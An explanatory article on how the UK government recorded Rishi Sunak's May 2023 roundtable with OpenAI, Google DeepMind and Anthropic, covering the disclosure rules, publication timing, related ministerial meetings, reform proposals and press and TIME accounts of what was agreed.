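# Downing Street's published record of Rishi Sunak's meeting with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023

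## The entry in the return and the rules behind it

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, met the heads of three artificial intelligence companies at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Every quarter the British government publishes a list, known as a transparency return, of each minister's meetings with outside organisations, alongside files on gifts, hospitality and overseas travel. Sunak's return for that quarter, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), has one row for the meeting.

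The row has four columns, which give Sunak's name, the date (2023-05-24), the organisations ("DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI") and the purpose of the meeting. Officials entered it as a roundtable for the main developers, about "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development". (Frontier AI is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei appear nowhere in the file. The row also doesn't mention an AI summit or access to the companies' models, although within three weeks Sunak had announced the summit held at Bletchley Park that November and had told an audience that the three companies would give the government early or priority access. Whether these omissions are significant depends on what the rules required officials to record.

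### The companies and British AI policy in spring 2023

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge the company with its own research team, Google Brain, under the name Google DeepMind, so the name in the 24 May row was a month out of date. Altman ran OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT brought large language models to the attention of the public and ministers. Amodei had been a research executive at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023.

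On 29 March 2023, eight weeks before the meeting, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI, published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed light regulation, with no AI statute and no AI regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, would apply five principles within their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The scheme gave no public body the right to examine a model before its release, so the government had to ask the companies if it wanted to test their newest systems.

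### The duty to publish

The obligation to publish ministers' meetings comes from the Ministerial Code, a set of conduct rules that each prime minister issues without statutory force. The government's web page for the *Ministerial Code* (2010) lists an edition of 22 December 2022 and then none until 6 November 2024, so the December 2022 text covers both the meeting and the publication of the return. UKPOL (2022), a site that reposts British political documents, reproduces the full text. Paragraph 8.14 includes the rule: "Departments will publish quarterly, details of Ministers' external meetings." Sunak inherited this wording from the edition that Boris Johnson issued seven months earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2022).

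Paragraph 8.14 does not define "details", set a deadline or provide a form. Under the same paragraph, a private secretary or another official should attend every discussion of government business. An official should therefore have sat in on the roundtable, and may well have taken notes, but the paragraph does not require anyone to publish them. Enforcement is also weak, because the Code makes the Prime Minister the ultimate judge of what standards ministers must meet, so Sunak was the ultimate judge of whether his own return met them.

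The detailed rules are in guidance that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, sends to other departments. It is not entirely clear what that guidance said in 2023, and government answers seem to conflict on whether it was public. When an MP asked what counted as a meeting for these returns, the minister Edward Argar replied that paragraph 8.14 clarified the scope and that detailed guidance was available online (Argar, 2022, in *Ministers*). But when an MP asked the Cabinet Office to publish the guidance, the government replied that it was "internal" and existed to help civil servants collect the data, according to an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

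A third statement makes the second more believable. On 14 December 2023, eight weeks after Sunak's return came out, the Cabinet Office minister Burghart (2023) told Parliament in *Government Transparency and Accountability* that the department would put a substantial update of the guidance online "for the first time", with effect from January 2024. The officials who compiled the April to June 2023 return were therefore probably working from instructions that the public could not read. Burghart said the update would also strengthen the descriptions of a meeting's purpose, make more senior civil servants publish their meetings, and set, for the first time, a target of publishing within 90 days of the end of a quarter.

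Two later Cabinet Office documents give the rules in full: *Ministers' gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings* (2024), dated 2 April 2024, and *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), from 30 January 2025. Neither applied in 2023, but they are the best available description of how a return is produced. Sunak's return matches them closely enough on naming that the older instructions were probably similar on that point.

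### From the private office to the website

Under the 2024 guidance, a minister's private office, the small team of civil servants who run the minister's working day, keeps a running record of meetings. The senior principal private secretary clears a draft, and the department sends it to the Cabinet Office's Transparency Data team within a month of the quarter's end. That team advises whether the draft follows the guidance. The minister or the senior principal private secretary then clears the final version, and the department posts it on the government website on a day that No 10 sets in the "grid", Downing Street's calendar of announcements. The Prime Minister's own office therefore picks the day for his records as well as for other ministers' records.

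The department publishes gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings as four separate spreadsheet files, so something relevant to the roundtable could in principle be in a different file from the meeting itself. A companion page, *How to publish ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings* (2024), even prescribes the title of the web page that holds the files.

The other files add almost nothing. *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP hospitality, April to June 2023* (2023) is a nil return, as expected, because it covers only hospitality Sunak received and he hosted this meeting. A gifts file would be relevant only if one of the companies had given him something of value (the 2024 threshold is £140). *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP overseas travel, April to June 2023* (2023) lists four trips: Reykjavik, Japan for the G7 summit, Moldova and Washington. None mentions AI in its stated purpose. Sunak announced the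 AI summit during the Washington trip of 6 to 8 June, yet the purpose column reads only "Bilateral meeting with President Biden". A purpose column can therefore leave out a lot even when there is no sign that anyone meant to hide anything.

Downing Street published three further files for the quarter that other ministers do not normally have:

- *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP official charity receptions, April to June 2023* (2023) includes two London Tech Week receptions, on 13 and 14 June, and nothing on 24 May.
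- *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP official visits, April to June 2023* (2023) gives a constituency and usually a one-word subject for each visit. It has no entry for 24 May and none on AI.
- *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP Chequers, April to June 2023* (2023), on official guests at the Prime Minister's country house, is another nil return.

### What belongs in each column

Under the 2024 guidance, the minister is listed by forename and surname, without titles. Colleagues from other departments who attend the same meeting need not be listed, and officials do not appear either. The 24 May row would therefore look the same whether Sunak met the three visitors alone or with other ministers and officials.

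**Date.** The form has a field for the date of a meeting but none for its time, length or place, so this meeting's location, Downing Street, is known from other sources.

**Organisation.** The guidance explains the row's most conspicuous gap, the missing names of Altman and the other company representatives. Departments should enter the organisation that met the minister "rather than the individual(s) representing the organisation", and the Cabinet Office repeats this in its list of things to leave out. Departments do name individuals who represent only themselves. They must also publish the names and job titles of newspaper and broadcasting proprietors, editors and senior executives, even if the occasion was purely social. Sunak's return follows this pattern, listing Rupert Murdoch as proprietor of News Corp in an entry dated three weeks before the roundtable.

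So the missing names are no sign of concealment, but they do limit what the row can prove. The entry would read "OpenAI" whether the company sent its chief executive or a junior policy officer. The row establishes that the companies had representatives there. Showing that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came in person requires another source, such as the joint statement that the government published the same day.

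Under the guidance, departments should list each organisation at a roundtable, and may use a collective description only where a full list is impracticable. Sunak's office listed three. If the same rules applied in 2023, and nobody invoked an exemption, those three were the only outside organisations present.

Under the later guidance, the stated purpose of a meeting should be a "meaningful and clear description" that captures the key topics and identifies any specific area of policy or legislation affected. The guidance does not allow phrases like "general discussion" or "introductory meeting". The Cabinet Office's model answer describes a discussion, during a visit to the National Space Centre, of the National Space Strategy and British investment in the space sector.

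The 24 May entry meets about half of that standard, since it gives a broad topic but names no policy. Officials were more specific about Sunak's meeting two days later with Alphabet, Google's parent company, for which the purpose column mentions the AI White Paper. But Burghart's statement implies that the instructions for describing a meeting's purpose were looser in 2023, so it would be unfair to call the entry a breach.

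The column is for topics and objectives, so officials do not have to record what the participants agreed, who asked for what, or what would happen next. An official could have written the same entry whether the companies promised access to their models during the meeting or the subject never came up. The entry mentions neither a summit nor model access, but that is very weak evidence about what the four men discussed. Under the 2024 wording, one could argue that either subject was a "key topic" and belonged in the entry if it took up much of the conversation. But that rule came later, and "risks and opportunities" is broad enough to cover nearly anything.

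### What departments may leave out

Some meetings never appear in a return. The 2024 and 2025 guidance tells departments to exclude information whose disclosure would engage an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and lists the sections most likely to apply, which are 23 and 24 (the security services and national security), 26 (defence), 35 and 36 (the making of government policy and the conduct of public affairs) and 43 (commercial interests). Talks about government testing of unreleased commercial models could plausibly fall under several of these. Departments should first consider whether a careful description would let them declare the meeting anyway, particularly if a public record of it already exists. The 24 May meeting had such a record because the government had announced it. There is no sign that officials relied on an exemption for this row, but the form would not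 show it if they had.

The limits on what must be declared leave a larger gap. The returns cover video meetings and phone calls that take the place of an official meeting, but not emails or letters. Special advisers, the political appointees who often do the preparatory work for a prime minister, publish only their meetings with senior media figures. A special adviser in No 10 could have spent weeks discussing the agenda with OpenAI without having to declare it. Senior officials do publish their meetings with outside organisations, under separate guidance.

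### The date of publication

The file is dated 19 October 2023, and the Cabinet Office page that holds the whole batch, *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), was published the same day. That is 148 days after the meeting, 111 days after the end of the quarter and 13 days before the Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November.

Under the later guidance, departments must publish April to June data by the end of September. Sunak's return would have missed that deadline by 19 days and Burghart's 90-day target by 21, but neither existed at the time. Comparing the return with those for neighbouring quarters can help show whether Downing Street held it back. Neville-Rolfe (2023), a Cabinet Office minister, said in a written statement on 20 July 2023 that the January to March data would be published that day and that the previous release was on 30 March.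 The two releases after Sunak's are the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings, July to September 2023* (2023) and *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings, October to December 2023* (2024).

| Quarter | Publication date | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 89 |
| January to March 2023 | 20 July 2023 | 111 |
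| April to June 2023 | 19 October 2023 | 111 |
| July to September 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 75 |
| October to December 2023 | 21 March 2024 | 81 |

The return that lists the roundtable took exactly as long to publish as the one before it. Both were slow, and the next two were quicker, around the time the government adopted its target. This looks like ordinary lateness across a whole batch of files, and nothing in the dates suggests that the entry about AI was treated differently.

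Even if the return had been published on the deadline, 30 September, the row would have appeared 129 days after the meeting. Most of the delay comes from the quarterly cycle. The government has since moved gifts and hospitality to a monthly list, the Cabinet Office's *Register of Ministers' Gifts and Hospitality*, but meetings and overseas travel remain quarterly. The Cabinet Office's collection page for them now includes returns up to the April to June 2026 quarter.

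## What the registers of ministers' meetings show together

The roundtable is one of 39 rows in *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023*, five of which mention AI in the purpose column. On 4 April Sunak met Greylock Partners, a Californian venture capital firm, about Britain's position in technology and the future of AI there. On 24 April he met DeepMind on its own. On 4 May he talked to Universal Music Group about, among other things, what AI would mean for the music industry. The roundtable followed on 24 May, and two days later he met Alphabet and its British arm about the AI White Paper and "regulatory guardrails".

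A dinner at No 10 on 12 June, held to open London Tech Week, is arguably a sixth. The purpose column doesn't mention AI, but the 32 names on the guest list include Google DeepMind and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

Officials described the 24 April meeting with DeepMind as being about "the opportunities and risks of frontier Artificial Intelligence development" and the UK's role in it. A month later they used nearly the same words for the roundtable, though they put risks before opportunities, a change too small to read much into. The repetition suggests that this was a stock phrase in Sunak's office, which makes the description of the roundtable even less informative than it looks.

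The previous quarter's file, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023), has one row about AI out of 38. On 13 February Sunak met OpenAI to discuss uses of AI in public services and to watch a demonstration of "a multimodal large language model", one that handles other data, such as images, as well as text. OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images, a month later. Sunak may therefore have seen GPT-4 before the public did, although the entry doesn't name the model.

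By 24 May, Sunak had met two of the three companies separately. In three months, the stated subject of the meetings had changed from using AI in public services to the risks and opportunities of building it.

### Other ministers' AI meetings

DSIT's ministers had far more of these meetings than the Prime Minister. *DSIT ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (DSIT, 2023) covers five ministers and has 29 rows that list AI as a subject. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, met DeepMind on 26 April and Anthropic on 27 April. So all three companies had met either Sunak or Donelan before the roundtable.

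Chloe Smith, who covered Donelan's maternity leave, met Dario Amodei on 14 June, three weeks after the roundtable. DSIT's entry lists him as "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)", whereas Sunak's office named only the company. Naming the individual is incorrect under the later guidance, but it is more useful to readers. On 29 June Smith met Ian Hogarth, an investor the government had just chosen to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new AI team with initial funding of £100 million.

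Ministers also met Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in May and begun warning in public about the dangers of AI. Smith and Jonathan Berry, a junior minister at DSIT, met him on 10 May. The Cabinet Office (2023) return for the quarter shows that Burghart met him on 18 May to "discuss AI risks". No other row in the DSIT or Cabinet Office file lists the risks of AI as a subject.

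On 13 June, after Sunak had met the companies, Berry, a junior minister, held an AI roundtable with 11 organisations. They included civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of AI), the Trades Union Congress and 5Rights, a children's rights charity. Sunak's return lists only companies and investors in its five AI rows, although he met charities and campaigners that quarter on other subjects, such as grooming gangs and suicide prevention.

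OpenAI does not appear in the DSIT or Cabinet Office files, and its only entry in Sunak's own return for the quarter is the roundtable. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had less contact with the government than Anthropic did, because other departments publish their own files and none of the files cover emails or meetings with political advisers.

### Chloe Smith's missing row

According to the joint statement that the government published on 24 May, Smith also attended the roundtable. Her list has meetings with BT on 23 May and two pharmaceutical companies on 25 May, but none on 24 May. Under the later Cabinet Office guidance, departments should record shared meetings consistently. This guidance did not apply in 2023, but departments often seem to have done so anyway. DSIT entered the 10 May meeting with Hinton and a 1 June roundtable with 15 AI companies under both Smith and Berry. The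 Cabinet Office listed the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, at a business event on 24 April with the same 20 organisations that appear in Sunak's row.

There are innocent explanations for the gap. DSIT may have regarded the roundtable as the Prime Minister's meeting, for his office to declare, or Smith may have joined for only a few minutes. It looks most likely that an official forgot to enter it, because Smith's rows contain other slips. One has a July date in a return that ends in June. Another, for a research roundtable on 9 June, includes the phrase "come back to for list", evidently a reminder to add the guests' names. Concealment makes little sense, since the government had announced her attendance on the day.

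Whatever the reason, someone who began with DSIT's file would find no sign that the technology secretary took part in this meeting.

The records of the 12 June dinner have a similar problem. Dowden's row for that date shares 20 names with Sunak's guest list, leaves out Google DeepMind and Cohere, and adds ten other organisations. Perhaps the Cabinet Office combined several London Tech Week events in one entry.

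### Sunak's returns after the roundtable

None of the three companies appears in *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023*, but Alphabet does, for a meeting on 27 July that had AI as one of its three topics. On 6 September Sunak discussed AI safety with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

The next file, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024), covers the period of the Bletchley Park summit. Six of its 33 rows mention AI, but the file again omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, along with the summit's sessions with companies. Officials may have treated the summit as an international conference rather than a set of external meetings. They did list "Tesla Inc/SpaceX/X Corp", three of Elon Musk's companies, for 2 November, the summit's second day, with AI safety and regulation among the topics. Sunak interviewed Musk before an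 audience in London that evening, and it is unclear whether the row refers to that event or to a private conversation. The only row that names the AI summit is for a regular meeting with the Archbishop of Canterbury on 3 November.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also absent from *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2024* (2024). It lists a telephone call with DeepMind on 28 March "to sound out potential honour nominee". Hassabis received a knighthood that month, so he was presumably the nominee, but officials entered only the company. They named the chief executive of Netflix in the entry for a similar call the day before.

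*Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024) lists another OpenAI meeting, about AI safety, on 8 April, 320 days after the roundtable. Anthropic appears only once in the six returns covering January 2023 to June 2024, for the roundtable.

Contact with the three companies probably passed to DSIT, the taskforce and Sunak's advisers, or took place at events that officials did not count as meetings. Either is much more likely than Sunak losing interest in the companies just as his government was preparing a summit about their products, which is what someone relying on these files alone might conclude.

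### Finding the companies in the files

The table lists every row for the three companies in those six returns and in the DSIT and Cabinet Office files for April to June 2023, with names spelled as officials typed them.

| Date | Minister | Name in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2023 | Sunak | OpenAI |
| 24 April 2023 | Sunak | DeepMind |
| 26 April 2023 | Donelan | Deepmind |
| 27 April 2023 | Donelan | Anthropic |
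| 24 May 2023 | Sunak | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak | Google Deepmind |
| 14 June 2023 | Smith | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| 14 June 2023 | Berry | Google Deepmind |
| 28 March 2024 | Sunak | Deep Mind |
| 8 April 2024 | Sunak | Open AI |

Searching Sunak's April to June 2023 file for "Altman", "Hassabis" or "Amodei", who all attended the roundtable, returns nothing. Searching for "Google DeepMind", the company's correct name by then, returns the June dinner but not the April meeting or the roundtable. A search for "DeepMind" returns all three if it ignores capitalisation.

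Searching by subject is no more reliable. A search for "AI" misses the recorded purpose of the April DeepMind meeting and the Universal Music one, because officials wrote "Artificial Intelligence" in full, and one DSIT row misspells it as "Artificial Inteligence". Across Sunak's six returns, a search for "OpenAI" misses the 2024 meeting because the name is written with a space. These small faults won't stop anyone who reads a whole file, but they matter more to someone tracking one company through dozens of files from different departments.

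### Complaints about the registers and the government's replies

The Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL), which advised the Prime Minister on ethics, and PACAC, the House of Commons committee that oversees the civil service, had both pressed for changes. *Transparency around Lobbying, responses to recommendations by CSPL and PACAC*, a scorecard by the British anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, compares their proposals with the replies of Sunak's government and of the Labour government that followed. Sunak's government gave many of its replies in the Cabinet Office's *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government*, which came out in July 2023, after the roundtable but before the return was published.

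To address scattered files and delay, the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted one searchable database for all departments and monthly publication. Sunak's government replied that it was building the database and would consider monthly releases once departments were using it. Labour made no public commitment to a database that included meetings, and said records of meetings would still be published quarterly.

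Departments then struggled to meet even the quarterly deadline. Unlock Democracy's *What's going on with the Ministerial Transparency Reports?* (2024) found that many published their January to March 2024 data about two months late. Sunak's file for the following quarter is dated 28 November 2024, 234 days after his second listed meeting with OpenAI alone and almost five months after he left office.

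PACAC asked for descriptions of meetings to give at least the policy area and any specific regulation, legislation or funding under discussion. The April 2024 guidance met most of this request. Unlock Democracy judged that most ministers had followed the guidance, but criticised Dowden and the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, for cursory entries. Spotlight on Corruption was more critical and thought nobody was monitoring compliance properly. Sunak's entry for the roundtable was fairly full by the standards of 2023, whereas DSIT's description of Donelan's meeting with Anthropic is "To discuss AI".

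**Officials and advisers.** The government accepted part of the case for publishing more officials' meetings. According to the Cabinet Office's *Business expenses, hospitality and meetings for senior officials, April to June 2026* (2026), the releases now cover permanent secretaries (who run departments), directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors in charge of the largest government projects. Most officials who work on AI policy day to day are probably too junior to be included.

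Sunak's government refused to add special advisers to the registers, saying that they cannot authorise spending or exercise statutory powers. This is a weak reason, because a lobbyist may care more about an adviser's influence on the minister than about the adviser's formal powers. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) recounts a Guardian report from May 2026 that the Prime Minister's main business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with big US technology companies.

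The government also declined to cover letters, emails, WhatsApp messages and impromptu calls. It argued that none of these is evidence of serious lobbying by itself, and that an approach that made progress would lead to a scheduled meeting. That is reasonable in many cases but not all. Transparency International UK points to WhatsApp messages in which Palantir, a US software company, lobbied a health minister to consider using its software on GP records. The messages became public only through a freedom of information request.

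### Reform by late 2026

By autumn 2026, the government had introduced neither the central database nor monthly publication of meetings. The Cabinet Office published the No 10 meetings file for April to June as a separate spreadsheet on 24 September, in *Ministerial overseas travel and meetings, April to June 2026* (2026). That was 86 days after the quarter ended, compared with 111 for the return that lists the roundtable. Research by three campaign groups, reported in the trade publication Local Government Lawyer, found that returns had generally been more timely since late 2024, though they still appeared three to six months after the meetings.

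The main proposal for change now comes from the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which replaced CSPL in October 2025. The Prime Minister asked it to review lobbying after allegations about the politician Peter Mandelson's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026). The commission reported in July 2026 and called for a register of all lobbying and a digital platform combining it with departments' records of meetings. It also recommended adding special advisers' meetings to the returns, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

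The Ethics and Integrity Commission was still waiting in October. Its chief executive wrote in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* that many of CSPL's earlier recommendations on lobbying "remain unacted upon". On 22 October its chair, Doug Chalmers, called the government's transparency data "patchy and disparate" in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*. He described the July report as a blueprint on the Prime Minister's desk and warned that momentum had slowed.

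### What a count of meetings can show

Transparency International UK counted 42 AI-related lobbying engagements in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, for UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament together. The group thinks the true figures are higher because so much contact goes unrecorded. The rise is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from better labelling. Donelan's meeting in April 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a frequent speaker on AI, was recorded as "to discuss DSIT priorities", so a search for AI would miss it. Fuller descriptions have been required since 2024, so more meetings will count as AI meetings even if ministers talk about AI no more than before.

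Counts are better evidence of who gets access. Transparency International UK cites an October 2026 finding by Spotlight on Corruption that 79% of the organisations lobbying the UK government on data centres over two years were businesses. Ministers recorded no meetings with environmental organisations and met only two community groups. The contrast between Sunak's AI meetings and Berry's civil society roundtable is similar evidence on a much smaller scale.

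Influence is harder to measure. Sunak's returns for 2023 have five rows for the Indian conglomerate Tata, two for OpenAI and one for Anthropic, but these counts don't measure the companies' relative influence. A dinner for 32 guests and a private meeting each take up one row, and the form doesn't record who asked for the meeting. At the roundtable, the government may have wanted something from the companies, such as access to their models, at least as much as they wanted something from the government.

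Monique Ryan, an Australian MP who wants ministers there to publish their diaries, concedes in *Who's in the room?* (Ryan, 2026) that a "diary won't tell us what was said in a meeting". Her example involves Amodei, who met Australia's prime minister in April 2026. Australians learned from documents released under freedom of information law, rather than from a diary, that officials had told the government Anthropic's investment would depend on "clarity of copyright settings".

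## Accounts of what was said at the meeting

Within hours of the roundtable, the UK Government published *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a short news story that officials labelled a joint statement between Sunak and the chief executives. Unlike the entry in the return, it establishes that the companies sent their chief executives, although it gives only their job titles and not their names. It also establishes that Chloe Smith attended as technology secretary, although DSIT never listed the meeting among hers.

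According to the statement, Sunak and the chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (dangers to humanity's survival). They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps the companies were considering, and ways for countries to cooperate on AI safety and regulation.

It is harder to tell who raised each subject. The record attributes several remarks to Sunak alone, including that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology and that Britain was well placed to lead international talks on guardrails. It attributes none to any individual chief executive. The phrase "existential threats" appears in a sentence about what everyone discussed, so either Sunak or one of his visitors may have raised the subject.

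The chief executives made two specific commitments: to work with the government so that its approach would respond to the speed of innovation, and to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The companies were to help the taskforce "deliver this", which refers to the previous sentence's aims of building up British AI capability and improving public services. Safety comes only in the next sentence, as something the taskforce would work on, so the second commitment is less clearly a forerunner of model testing than it may sound. The text contains nothing about a summit or access to models before their release. "Voluntary actions" could conceivably include access, but the companies were only "considering" those.

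The statement was issued in both sides' names, so neither could easily disown it, which makes it good evidence for what it includes. It is much poorer evidence about what it leaves out, partly because it appeared so quickly. Sunak wrote on Twitter that he had met the three men "this evening", in a post reproduced by the technology site EM360Tech. *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (Blewett, 2023) was quoting from the statement by 21:47. Officials had at most a few hours after the meeting to write the statement and clear it with three companies, so they had probably drafted most of it beforehand. They could easily have left out anything that Sunak raised unexpectedly or that a chief executive conceded at the meeting.

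Other reports that week mostly repeated the statement, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Blewett and Reuters' Sandle added the names of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, which Sunak had given in his post, and Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* placed the meeting at Sunak's office.

Sunak's own remarks are slightly more useful. In the Twitter post he described the subject as "how the UK can provide international leadership on AI". That would fit a conversation about a summit, but he didn't mention one. The following Tuesday he told broadcasters that he had met the chief executives to discuss guardrails and the type of regulation needed "to keep us safe", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. STV's report of those remarks doesn't mention access to models either.

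### TIME's account

The only detailed narrative of the meeting, Billy Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, appeared in TIME on 16 January 2025, almost twenty months later. Perrigo writes that the visitors posed for photographs in Sunak's private office and then went next door to the cabinet room, where Sunak and his officials sat along one side of the table, facing the chief executives and some of their advisers.

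Sunak and his guests began politely by discussing what AI could do for the British economy. He then surprised them by turning to the risks, asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the AI Safety Summit and got each of them to agree to give the government access to their latest models before release, so that the taskforce could test the models for dangers.

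Perrigo attributes the sentence about the declaration to "two people with knowledge of the meeting", who could have attended it or heard about it afterwards. He doesn't separately attribute the sentences about the summit and access. The same two people probably supplied those details too, but he doesn't say so.

The declaration was almost certainly the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center, an American non-profit, wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. The other well-known declaration of that spring, an open letter from March, called for a six-month pause in AI development and doesn't match Perrigo's description. The center released its statement on 30 May, six days after the roundtable, so by Perrigo's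 account Sunak was asking about a document that the public had not yet seen.

Sunak may have known of the text before it was announced. The center verified signatories by email or personal contact and listed them in its announcement, so it must have collected their names beforehand, and the three men could well have signed by 24 May. Downing Street could also have heard about it from Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory, who had met three of Sunak's ministers that month, or from the companies, which were in touch with Sunak's advisers. But there is no report of anyone passing the text to Sunak.

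Alternatively, the two people may have confused two events. When the statement came out, Sunak shared it on Twitter, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In the same round of interviews, he talked about both the extinction warning and his meeting with the chief executives the week before. Someone recalling that fortnight a year and a half later could easily have misremembered the declaration as having been made in the cabinet room.

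The second reading seems slightly more likely because it doesn't require a leak and because nothing in Sunak's reported comments suggests that he had already questioned the signatories about their statement. This detail is not a good reason to reject the rest of Perrigo's account, since the joint statement independently confirms that the meeting covered existential threats.

The visitors' surprise is a little odd, because six days before the meeting Sunak had told reporters at the G7 summit in Japan that AI needed "guardrails", according to Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). His office had also recorded that he and DeepMind discussed the risks of frontier AI at their April meeting.

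The British government may have received earlier warnings too. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article based on dozens of interviews, reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. According to Dunn, Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had once worked with Altman, arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Dunn also writes that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat, and that Altman played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake in "early 2023".

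None of this can be shown to have happened at the roundtable. The deepfake fits better with 13 February, when OpenAI gave Sunak a demonstration, and Hassabis could have given his briefing at the April meeting. Dunn is also imprecise about dates. He puts Hinton's warning to the minister Alex Burghart "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the Cabinet Office return records their meeting on 18 May 2023. They may have met twice, but the return is the better source for the date. If the chief executives were surprised on 24 May, it was probably by how bluntly Sunak asked about extinction, since his interest in the risks was already known.

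### Whether the companies promised access that day

Perrigo's most important claim is that the three companies promised access at the meeting, and his article is the only source for that. Sunak announced the promise 19 days later, on 12 June, in the UK Government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the companies had "committed to give early or priority access", but didn't say in that passage when they had done so. TIME presents the announcement as news of a deal that Sunak had struck at the roundtable.

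There are two reasons for doubt, but neither is very strong. First, the government recorded nothing more specific in the joint statement than the companies' agreement to work with the taskforce. But if officials wrote most of the statement in advance, they could hardly have included a promise that Sunak had yet to extract. Second, a separate TIME profile of Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak on AI, dates the access deals to June 2023. But the profile credits the deals to the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist until November, so its wording is loose and June may be the month the deals were announced.

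The companies also had a motive for keeping quiet on the day. According to TIME, the government negotiated the wording of the promise with them, and it was still vague when Sunak announced it. The chief executives could have agreed in principle at the meeting and left their staff to negotiate what the promise meant.

The government and the companies therefore most likely agreed in principle on 24 May and settled on the wording by 12 June. This fits all the sources, but only one article supports an agreement on 24 May. Sunak may only have asked for access at the meeting and received his answer over the following weeks. If Perrigo's two sources worked for the government, they had some reason to remember the request as an immediate success.

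The invitation to the summit has a similar problem. On 8 November 2023, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, Clifford told MPs that Sunak had decided "in the summer" to hold the summit, which, taken literally, is after the roundtable. Clifford was probably speaking loosely. Sunak announced the summit during his Washington trip of 6 to 8 June, so the decision can't have come much later than the end of May.

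Perrigo describes the event as one Britain was planning to host in November. In his 12 June speech, Sunak promised a summit "later this year" without naming a month, so Perrigo may have added the month to show readers which summit he meant. It would have made sense for Sunak to check, before announcing the summit, whether the three most important guests would come.

### The letters about two jobs at Anthropic

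In 2025 Anthropic hired two people who had attended the meeting for the government. Both had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers and officials on new jobs. The committee's published letters contain facts about the meeting that had not been public before.

The first *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, published on 24 June, concerns Liam Booth-Smith, who was Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street and is now a member of the House of Lords. He had applied for an advertised full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. He told the committee that he had attended the roundtable as an observer, did not speak at it or talk to anyone from Anthropic afterwards, and had no other dealings with the company while in government.

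Neither the return nor the joint statement lists Booth-Smith as present. As a special adviser he did not have to declare the meeting, so his attendance might never have become public without the job application. He himself claimed that he stayed silent, and he had an interest in making his role sound small. The Cabinet Office confirmed his contact with Anthropic, but ACOBA does not record that it also confirmed his silence.

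The committee saw only a "limited" risk that people would view the job as a reward for what Booth-Smith had done in office. It gave weight to the fact that he was an observer and had taken no part in decisions specific to Anthropic. It was more concerned about influence, because Anthropic was expanding in Britain and wanted government work.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments issued its *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak on 9 October. He was to be a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic's leadership on economic and geopolitical trends. He said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. He told the committee that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition.

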